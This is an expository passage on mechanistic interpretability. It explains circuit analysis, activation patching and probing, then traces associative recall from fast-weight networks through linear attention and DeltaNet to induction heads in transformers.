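# Circuit Analyses of Associative Recall, Factual Recall and Gender Bias in Language Models

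## The three tasks and the parts of a transformer

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a neural network produces a particular behaviour. A researcher picks a narrow task, looks for the internal components that carry it out, and tests the explanation by altering those components and measuring the output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that the method took its present form around 2020 in work on vision models and that researchers then extended it to language models. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Three small tasks recur in circuit studies of language models, and one prompt for each shows how they differ.

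In associative recall, a prompt pairs keys with values and then repeats one key, and the model must give the value paired with it. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C". The letters are the keys and the numbers are the values, so the correct continuation is 3, which followed C the first time. The pairs are new in each prompt, so a model can learn in training how to find the answer, but it must get the answer from the prompt.

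In factual recall, the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the prompt doesn't contain it. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the example "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". A fact of this kind has a subject (Beats Music), a relation (is owned by) and an attribute (Apple). Geva and colleagues analyze only prompts that the model completes correctly, since otherwise there is no recall to explain.

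For the third task, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaces "nurse", the figures become 2.4% and 31.5%. Gender is part of the meaning of "man" (factual gender) but is only associated with "nurse" (stereotypical gender), and the nurse prompt has no correct answer. The preference for "she" comes from the weights, as "Apple" does, but it reflects a statistical tendency in how people write about nurses rather than a fact. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model uses the same components for such tendencies as for facts.

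### From tokens to probabilities

Most of the models in this literature are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 12 in GPT-2 small, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Geva and colleagues also studied. Each layer consists of an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (a multilayer perceptron, or small feed-forward network), and both add their output to the vector that is already there. Write x(l) for the vector at one token position after layer l, a(l) for the output of attention and m(l) for the output of the MLP. Then

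x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

This running vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and components in different layers affect one another only through what they add to it. What one component adds stays there until another removes it. Applying the equation from the first layer to the last shows that the final vector is the embedding plus everything the sublayers added. Much of circuit analysis relies on this sum, because researchers can use it to estimate how much one term contributed to the final answer. The split into separate contributions is approximate because the equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step through which a change in one component can slightly change the scale of the others.

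Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention sublayer has several heads (12 in GPT-2 small) that run in parallel and whose outputs add up. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. For the current position i, it compares the query with the key at each position j up to and including i:

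score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

Queries and keys thus determine which positions a head attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that these two operations are separable. In the recall prompt, a head at the final C could solve the task by attending only to the 3 and copying it. But the embedding of 3 contains no information about the C before it, so the query has nothing to match. Induction heads, which find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, depend on an earlier layer to add that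 information. Information also has to move between positions in the factual prompt, because the model makes its prediction at "by" and anything about Beats Music has to reach that position through attention in some layer.

The MLP works on each position separately. With z as its input, and leaving out constant terms,

m = W₂ σ(W₁ z)

The matrix W₁ maps z to a much longer vector, σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry, and W₂ maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. In GPT-2 the input z is x(l−1) + a(l), so it includes the attention output from the same layer. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so z is x(l−1). One can read the formula as a lookup in which each row of W₁ detects a pattern in the input, and the matching column of W₂ is the vector that the layer adds when the pattern is present. Researchers therefore describe MLP layers as key-value memories,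 and many suspect that these layers store a model's facts.

"Key" and "value" have now acquired three meanings, which are easy to confuse.

| Where the words occur | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The associative recall task | A token in the prompt, such as C | The token paired with it, such as 3 |
| An attention head | A vector that helps decide how much weight a position gets | A vector holding what the head can copy from that position |
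| An MLP layer described as a memory | A row of W₁, which responds to a pattern in the input | A column of W₂, which the layer adds when the pattern occurs |

For example, the token 3 is a value in the associative recall task, and every attention head also computes a key vector and a value vector at that token's position.

After the last layer, the model projects the residual stream onto the vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score, or logit. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Recent models vary the attention and MLP layers. Barez and colleagues mention grouped-query attention and gated MLPs in Llama 3 and a mixture-of-experts design in DeepSeek-V3. These variants change how a model computes a(l) and m(l), but the model still adds both to the residual stream.

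### Circuits and how researchers test them

A transformer's computation forms a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects one node to another if the first node's output can be part of the second's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that researchers identify as carrying out one task. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small picks the right one of two names. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". The paper attributes most of the model's performance on this task to 26 attention heads acting at particular token positions, which make up about 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

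The simplest way to test a component is ablation, which means removing its contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output having its usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This keeps information that is constant across those prompts, such as the fact that a head is passing on a name, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is.

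Activation patching is more selective. It uses a second, corrupted prompt that no longer supports the original answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation replaced by the saved clean one. If the original answer comes back, that component carried something the answer depends on. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, or restrict the replacement to a single connection between components, which is called path patching.

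The results of activation patching depend heavily on the corrupted prompt, because the method traces only the difference between the two texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Changing the landmark to the Louvre picks out the components that process the landmark and its location, while using an Italian version of the sentence picks out those that detect the language. A component that behaves identically on both prompts, such as one that signals that a place name comes next, will not show up, however necessary it is. Some studies skip the second text and add random noise to the embeddings, as in the original form of causal tracing.

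The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competitor. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the figures from Vig and colleagues correspond to a she-minus-he difference of about 2.0 for the nurse and −2.6 for the man. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most. Components that raise both answers equally, such as those that just make a pronoun likely, don't affect it, and it is roughly linear in the residual stream, so contributions add. Probabilities are not linear in this way, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can add one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting probability. However, the model favours the wrong answer in a corrupted run, so a patch that simply damages the model can lower that answer's logit and be mistaken for a recovery.

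The following example uses the nurse prompt, with "man" for "nurse" as the corruption. All the numbers are invented.

| Run | Logit difference, she minus he (invented) |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 2.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | −2.5 |
| Corrupted prompt, with the clean activation of head H | −1.6 |
| Clean prompt, with the corrupted activation of head H | 0.2 |
| Clean prompt, with everything outside a proposed circuit corrupted | 1.55 |

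The gap between the clean and the corrupted run is 4.5. Restoring head H in the corrupted run recovers 0.9 of that gap (20%), while corrupting H in the clean run removes 1.8 (40%). In mediation analysis, each of these changes is an indirect effect, the part of the prompt's influence that passes through H.

The two percentages differ because restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Suppose H works only in combination with a second head. Restoring H alone then has little effect because the second head is still corrupted, but corrupting H alone breaks the combination. If the two heads are interchangeable, restoring H alone can bring the behaviour back, but corrupting it has little effect because the other head still works. Wang and colleagues found this second case in GPT-2 small, where some heads began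 copying names only after the usual heads had been ablated.

The last row of the table tests the circuit as a whole. Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Hanna and colleagues normalise it so that 0 stands for the model on the corrupted prompt and 1 for the full model on the clean one:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

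In the example, this is (1.55 + 2.5) / (2.0 + 2.5) = 0.9. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. The score can exceed 1, because some heads make the correct answer less likely and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. A faithfulness score also depends on the ablation method, so it means little unless that method is reported. Wang and colleagues add two criteria, completeness (the circuit contains all the components the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no irrelevant ones).

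Patching components one at a time has a limit that the invented example does not show. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that shifts the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head changes. Single patches generally cannot answer this because they never produce that combination of states. Kadu and colleagues produced it directly for one connection in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and the later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The limit therefore mattered little in that case, and their method can be used to check others.

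### Why probes are not enough

An older way of studying activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. A probe at the position of "nurse" might well predict whether a profession is stereotypically female. That would show that the information is present at that position, but not that the model uses it to choose between "she" and "he", which is why Vig and colleagues turned to interventions. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property, and a sufficiently flexible probe can even score well by exploiting noise. Training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there corrects for this flexibility, but doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

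Finding information in the residual stream is also weak evidence that the model uses it, because the stream contains so much information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output. An intervention can test directly whether the model uses the information. In amnesic probing, researchers erase the information that a probe has found and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. The original experiments, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises, found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the task depends on the information.

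Probing and patching can give conflicting results about the same tokens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares the two methods in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use a position. Patching showed that the middle-layer tokens affected the answer, but not what information they carried. Circuit studies usually investigate that with other measurements. Wang and colleagues inspected where each head's attention weights fell, and Geva and colleagues projected intermediate activations onto the vocabulary to see which words scored highest.

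## Associative recall in fast-weight networks

Researchers studied associative recall in recurrent networks before transformers existed. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. To answer "c9k8j3f1??c" with the digit that followed c, the network has to hold four letter-digit pairs until it reaches the query, "??c". Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, pointed out that neither of the network's two kinds of memory, the hidden state and the weights, suits this task. The capacity of the hidden state grows only in proportion to its number of units, H. The weights hold on the order of H² numbers, but training typically changes them only at the end of a sequence, so they capture what many sequences have in common and cannot record that c went with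 9 in this one. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design with gates that help it keep information for longer, has the same limit because its memory of the current sequence is also proportional to H.

Ba and colleagues added a third kind of memory, a matrix of fast weights that changes at every step and gradually decays. They were motivated partly by biology. Working memory lasts from about 100 milliseconds to minutes, which is longer than neural firing and shorter than lasting changes in synapses, but similar to temporary synaptic changes. The storage scheme comes from the associative memories of Willshaw (1969), Kohonen (1972) and Hopfield (1982). These networks reconstruct each pattern from one set of weights that all the patterns share, which limits how many they can store. A matrix of N² weights can store at most N real-valued vectors of length N, and Hopfield's rule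 can store only about 0.15N binary ones.

### Writing to the memory and reading from it

Let h(t) be the hidden state at step t and A(t) the fast-weight matrix, which starts at zero. The network writes to the matrix with a fixed rule:

A(t) = λA(t−1) + η h(t)h(t)ᵀ

The outer product h(t)h(t)ᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of h(t). The decay rate λ is slightly below 1, so old content fades, and η sets the strength of each new write.

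Reading takes place while the network computes its next hidden state. It first forms a preliminary state from the previous state and the new input x(t), using the ordinary slow weights W and C and a nonlinear function f:

h₀(t+1) = f(W h(t) + C x(t))

An inner loop then revises this state S times:

hₛ₊₁(t+1) = f(W h(t) + C x(t) + A(t) hₛ(t+1))

The first two terms stay the same throughout the loop. The third term pulls the state towards earlier states that resemble it. The state at the end of the loop becomes h(t+1). Dot products between hidden states can become very large or very small, so Ba and colleagues apply layer normalisation before f. On the retrieval task, extra rounds of the loop made little difference.

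The term A(t)hₛ(t+1) turns out to be a form of attention. Applying the write rule from the first step onwards gives

A(1) = η h(1)h(1)ᵀ

A(2) = η [λ h(1)h(1)ᵀ + h(2)h(2)ᵀ]

A(t) = η Σ λ^(t−τ) h(τ)h(τ)ᵀ, summing over τ from 1 to t.

Now multiply the last line by the current state, written q for short. Each term contains h(τ)h(τ)ᵀq, and the order of multiplication does not matter, so one can work out h(τ)ᵀq first. That is a single number, the dot product of the earlier state with the current one. Hence

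A(t)q = η Σ λ^(t−τ) [h(τ)·q] h(τ)

The result is a sum of all past hidden states, each weighted by its similarity to the current state and by its age. An attention head computes nearly the same thing if the current state is its query and each past state is both a key and a value. Unlike the attention head, the fast-weight version has no softmax, so its weights need not sum to one, and it favours recent states. Ba and colleagues ran their simulations with the right-hand side of this equation, which takes less computation than building A when the sequence has fewer steps than the hidden state has units.

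### Interference between stored pairs

To see when this memory works, suppose a hidden state has four units. The first two represent a letter and the last two a digit (1, 0 for a 9 and 0, 1 for an 8). The memory holds the states from just after "c9" and just after "k8", with λ and η set to 1. The query is the letter c with no digit, (1, 0, 0, 0).

| | Orthogonal letters | Overlapping letters |
|---|---|---|
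| State after "c9" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| State after "k8" | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 1) |
| Dot products with the query | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.6 |
| Vector read from A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1.36, 0.48, 1, 0.6) |
| Strength of 9 and of 8 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.6 |

In the first column the two letters are orthogonal (their dot product is zero), and the memory returns the "c9" state unchanged. In the second column the letter k partly resembles c, so the query also retrieves 60% of the "k8" state. The "c9" state is still the stronger of the two, but decay can reverse the order. Ba and colleagues used λ = 0.9 for their retrieval task. If k8 came three pairs after c9, the "c9" state would be six steps older and its relative strength would fall to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, below the 0.6 for "k8". The hidden units in their network cannot take negative values, so two states are orthogonal only if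 no unit is active in both.

In this example, the slow weights must also learn to keep the c in the state after the 9, because otherwise the query would match no state that contains a 9. In a recurrent network, the term W h(t) can carry the letter forward by one step. Induction heads in transformers also need information about the previous token, which an earlier layer provides.

### The retrieval task

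To build each string, Ba and colleagues drew letters without repetition, paired each with a random digit, and added two question marks and one of the letters. The target is the digit paired with that final letter, so it is 9 for "c9k8j3f1??c" and 5 for "j0a5s5z2??a". They generated 100,000 strings for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. The fast-weight network had a single recurrent layer. They compared it with an LSTM, an associative LSTM (A-LSTM), which adds a key-value memory, and an IRNN, a plain recurrent network whose recurrent weights start as a scaled identity matrix. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

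| Hidden units | Fast weights | A-LSTM | LSTM | IRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.81 | 60.13 | 60.81 | 62.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.62 | 1.85 | 60.23 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

The 20-unit LSTM probably had not learned any of the pairs, although its error rate was below the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. Always answering with the most frequent of the four random digits in the string is wrong about 62% of the time, and it requires no memory of which letter went with which digit. All three comparison models had error rates close to 62% at 20 units. At 100 units they solved the task or nearly did, so the advantage of fast weights here is that they need fewer units. However, comparing models with equal numbers of units favours fast weights, because a 20-unit network with fast weights has a 400-entry matrix for temporary storage as well as its hidden state.

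Keller, Sridhar and Wang (2018) reproduced the result in *Fast Weight Long Short-Term Memory*. With 20 units, a fast-weight network got 98.7% correct and a layer-normalised LSTM got 37.8%. The gap was wider with 15 pairs, where an LSTM of 100 units got only 18.4% right and a fast-weight network of 50 units got 100%. They then rearranged the strings so that all the keys came before all the values, as in "abcd1234??b", where the answer is 2. The accuracy of the 20-unit fast-weight network fell to 55.5%. With eight pairs, accuracy was between 29% and 31% at every size they tried, about the same as the 30% from always choosing the most frequent digit. This fits the point about slow weights, because the network can no longer form a pair by carrying a letter forward one step. Combining fast weights with an LSTM raised accuracy on these eight-pair strings to about 93% at 50 units.

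Ba and colleagues built the mechanism into the network and judged it by accuracy, whereas a circuit analysis looks for a mechanism that training has produced. The equations specify exactly what the matrix computes, but the paper doesn't examine which past states a trained network retrieves or what happens when one is removed. The results also aren't evidence about whether a language model trained on ordinary text would learn to do anything similar.

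Ba's version also did badly on longer material. Schlag, Munkhdalai and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory*, tested it on an endless stream of short stories and questions, in which old facts go out of date. It answered 13.22% of the questions correctly, against 80.88% for an LSTM and 96.75% for their own fast-weight model, which can replace a stored association. They suggest that Ba's version failed because it cannot remove old associations and has a fixed decay rate. This is a conjecture, since they found no settings under which its training converged.

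### The link to linear attention

Ba and colleagues started with a fast-weight matrix and arrived at attention. One can also start with a transformer's attention head and arrive at fast weights, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber did in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). Without the softmax and the scaling factor, a head with query q outputs the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with q. Regrouping the multiplication as before gives

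y = Σ v(j) [k(j)·q] = (Σ v(j)k(j)ᵀ) q

The bracketed sum on the right is a matrix M that changes by one outer product per token:

M(i) = M(i−1) + v(i)k(i)ᵀ

The head doesn't have to keep the earlier keys and values, because M contains all it needs. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, note that Ba's network is the special case in which the hidden state is both key and value. With separate keys and values, a memory can return the 9 alone, whereas Ba's returns a whole state containing both c and 9. The idea of a network that learns to write such outer products goes back to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with showing that those networks are equivalent to unnormalised attention, and Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) with converting the attention in transformers to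 this form. Such models are called linear transformers because the computation they need grows linearly with the length of the text, while for ordinary attention it grows with the square of the length.

The drawback is that interference returns. In the overlapping example, the right pair scored 1 and the wrong one 0.6. If the query vector is made ten times longer, the scores become 10 and 6, and a softmax gives the right pair 98% of the weight. In a linear memory, the same change multiplies both contributions by ten, so the wrong digit is still 60% as strong as the right one. Irie and Gershman conclude that without a sharpening function like softmax, even a memory that keeps every key and value is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size.

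Such a matrix can store at most d pairs without interference, because keys with d entries can include at most d mutually orthogonal vectors. Schlag and colleagues trained models with 64-entry keys to recall between 20 and 600 pairs. Linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Versions that first mapped the keys to 128, 256 or 384 dimensions began to fail at about that many pairs. Softmax attention did best, although it had trouble converging fully above 500 pairs.

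### DeltaNet and its descendants

Adding outer products also makes it impossible to correct an association. If a text pairs c with 9 and later with 4, the matrix holds both, and a query for c returns their sum. Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive rule with one that first looks up what the matrix currently returns for the new key:

M(i) = M(i−1) + β [v(i) − M(i−1)k(i)] k(i)ᵀ

The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current input. With β = 1 and keys of length one, the update replaces the old value for the current key with the new one. Values stored under orthogonal keys don't change, whereas a general decay would weaken them too. This update is the delta rule, an error-correcting method that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, and the resulting model is DeltaNet.

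Some interference remains under this rule. Suppose the model stores c9 and then k8 with β = 1, using the overlapping letter codes from the table. A query for k now returns exactly 8, but a query for c returns 0.64 of the 9 plus 0.6 of the 8. Under the additive rule, the query for c would return all of the 9 plus 0.6 of the 8, so making the newer pair exact weakens the older one.

When Schlag and colleagues tested recall with keys whose values changed partway through, the additive rule failed and the delta rule did best. They then trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. At 40 million parameters, an ordinary transformer reached 34.1, a linear transformer 38.3 and a linear transformer with the delta rule 35.5. At 90 million parameters, the figures were 29.6, 33.0 and 31.5. The delta rule therefore closed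 about two thirds of the gap at the smaller size and less than half at the larger.

Their training algorithm had to process tokens one after another, which kept the models small. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a way to process many tokens at once and trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It predicted text better than Mamba, a state space model of similar size. Many of these architectures differ mainly in how they update the matrix, which is easier to see in a common notation. Here M is the old matrix, and λ and β now vary with the input, except in Ba's network.

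| Model | New matrix | Treatment of old content |
|---|---|---|
| Ba's fast weights | λM + η hhᵀ | Fades at a fixed rate |
| Linear attention | M + vkᵀ | Stays |
| Mamba-2 | λM + vkᵀ | Fades at a rate that depends on the input |
| DeltaNet | M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ | The new value replaces the one under the same key |
| Gated DeltaNet | λM + β(v − λMk)kᵀ | Fades, and the new value replaces the old |

Kimi Delta Attention refines the last of these rules. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), it gives each dimension of the key its own decay rate, so a model can preserve some features while quickly forgetting others. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on this form of attention.

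## Induction heads and recall from context

Transformers can also recall pairs they have just read, although, unlike fast-weight networks, they have no recurrent connection that could carry a letter forward to the digit after it. Elhage and colleagues worked out how by training transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs, and reading the algorithm from the weights. They called the component that does this an induction head. It has become a standard example, and Barez and colleagues use it as a case study in three parts of their survey. Researchers broadly agree on how induction heads copy text, but they disagree about how much of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt depends on them.

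### The two-head circuit

In the recall prompt "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the circuit that finds the 3 has two attention heads. At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the preceding token and adds its identity to the residual stream. The vector at the 3 then encodes both the 3 and the C before it. An induction head in the second layer acts at the final C. Its query matches positions whose previous token was C, so it attends to the 3 and copies it, which raises the logit for 3.

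| Token in the prompt | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the previous-token head | – | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |
| Match with the query for C | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

Suppose, for illustration, that the matching position scores 5 and the other eight score 0. The softmax then gives the 3 about 95% of the attention. The earlier C gets almost none, because each position is matched by the token before it, not by its own token.

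The match is possible because the induction head's key includes what the earlier head wrote. Let e(j) be the embedding of the token at position j, and let P be the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. Leaving out all other heads, the residual stream at position j after the first layer is

x(j) = e(j) + P e(j−1)

Let K and Q be the induction head's key and query matrices, and i the current position. Apart from scaling, and ignoring what the first layer adds at position i, the attention score is

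score(i, j) = [Q e(i)] · [K e(j)] + [Q e(i)] · [K P e(j−1)]

The term with e(j) compares the current token with the token at position j, and the term with e(j−1) compares it with the token at position j−1. In an induction head, the e(j−1) term dominates.

Heads compose when a later head uses an earlier head's output as part of its input. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three forms of composition by where that output enters the later head. In K-composition, which induction heads use here, it becomes part of the key. In Q-composition, it becomes part of the query. In V-composition, it becomes part of the value, which changes what the later head copies rather than where it attends. V-composition mattered little in the two-layer model they analyzed.

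Attention heads in a one-layer model cannot compose. The model can contain a previous-token head and a copying head, but both work directly on the embeddings, so neither can use the other's output. Without the e(j−1) term, the score for a position depends only on the token there, the current token and their positions. At most, a head can learn in training which tokens tend to follow C, attend to any of them that occur in the prompt, and copy them. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did a substantial amount of this kind of copying. It helps with ordinary text but not with the recall prompt, where all four digits are equally plausible after C.

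Heads in one-layer models also make characteristic errors. A head that raises the probability of "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise that of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". The current token ("in" or "at") affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep", so the head raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay" in either case.

To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although the model could not have learned the order of the random tokens from its training text. The weights were also consistent with this behaviour. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which means roughly that groups of tokens raise their own scores. In every induction head, both the matching matrix and the copying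 matrix were strongly positive by this measure. Elhage and colleagues treat this as good evidence rather than proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

Trained models don't always use the minimal circuit. After publication, the researchers corrected a software error in their measure of composition and found that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which may help them match longer stretches of text. GPT-2 seems to have a different mechanism as well. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head uses that position in its query to attend to the token that followed that occurrence. This mechanism uses Q-composition and works only in models that add position information to the residual stream.

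### A definition by behaviour

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the work to 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Most of these models have MLPs, which make the weights much harder to interpret, so the researchers defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, regardless of the circuit that produces it. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens excludes heads that merely attend to plausible continuations, such as the copying heads in one-layer models.

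Their larger claim concerns in-context learning, a term with two meanings. It often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model has to complete a new one. Olsson and colleagues used a broader meaning, the general tendency of models to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured it as

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

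Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged here over many texts. In trained models the score was about −0.4, so the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including heads that match and copy approximately, might explain most of this improvement in models of every size.

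### Six arguments for a larger role

The first argument is that induction heads formed in the same period of training as most in-context learning. In models with more than one layer, this period was roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training (closer to 1 to 3 billion in the smallest models), and in-context learning improved abruptly. Before this phase change, the loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 below the loss at token 50. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. The loss curve also had a visible bump during the phase change. One-layer models had no phase change and never formed induction heads.

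The changes in individual predictions also looked like induction. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence is correlational, and Olsson and colleagues point out a possible confound. Models may learn to compose heads in general at this point, and induction heads may be only one of several results. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had about 15 snapshots each, compared with 200 for each small model.

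To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could implement induction. Each head's key at position j became a mixture of the keys at j and at the position before it:

new k(j) = s k(j) + (1 − s) k(j−1)

Training sets a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With these "smeared" keys, a head can use information about the previous token without relying on a previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The experiment shows that giving a head access to the previous token is enough to produce the improvement in a small model, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in larger ones.

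Ablation gives the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, at many points in training. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the results supported the same conclusion but are harder to interpret, because removing a head also changes the input to later MLPs. One six-layer model had an induction head whose removal had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score. The researchers had no complete ablations for their full-scale models, which the larger claim is mainly about.

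"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on examples for its evidence about large models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also matched text more loosely. One attended from a word in a French or German sentence to the English counterpart of the next word. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of this head's attention from each colon went to the right places in earlier lines of the same type, even though the words differed. These examples show that the same head can do both exact and looser matching, but not how much the model's answers depend on it or how common such heads are.

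The two remaining arguments are inferences. The first is that a head that copies what followed the most similar earlier text is using a nearest-neighbour method. Such methods improve with more examples, so the head must help with some later tokens. The second is that the measurements look so alike in small and large models that the mechanism is probably the same. However, the score was about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Few-shot ability grows with model size, so the score cannot be a good measure of it.

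Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong and causal in small models, with or without MLPs. In large models they rated it as medium, based on correlations and knowledge of the mechanism. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models.

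### Copying tokens and copying words

Later experiments on larger models support the narrower claim that induction heads copy text literally, and also show that models have a second way to copy meaningful text. A word often has several tokens, and its translation may have a different number, so a head that copies one token at a time can't easily translate. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

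The researchers used activation patching. The clean prompt contained a sequence of random tokens followed by a name or word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing), and then repeated the random tokens and the first token of the word. The corrupted prompt had a different first half, so the model had nothing to copy. The researchers patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run at the position just before the repeated word. If this raised the probability of "ax", the second token of the word, the head carried information about more than the next token. To find heads that copy single tokens, they used only random tokens and measured the probability of the next one.

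The two measures picked out largely different heads. Token induction heads attended to the next token, as in the original account. Concept induction heads attended to the last token of the next word, where models tend to gather information about the whole word. When the tokens were random, no head raised the probability of the second token by more than a third of the largest effect for real words and names, so the concept induction heads weren't simply copying several tokens at a time.

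Ablation separated the two routes most clearly in Llama-2-7b. The researchers gave the model a list of ten words and the start of a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise transformed the first.

| Task | Token induction heads ablated | Concept induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
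| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

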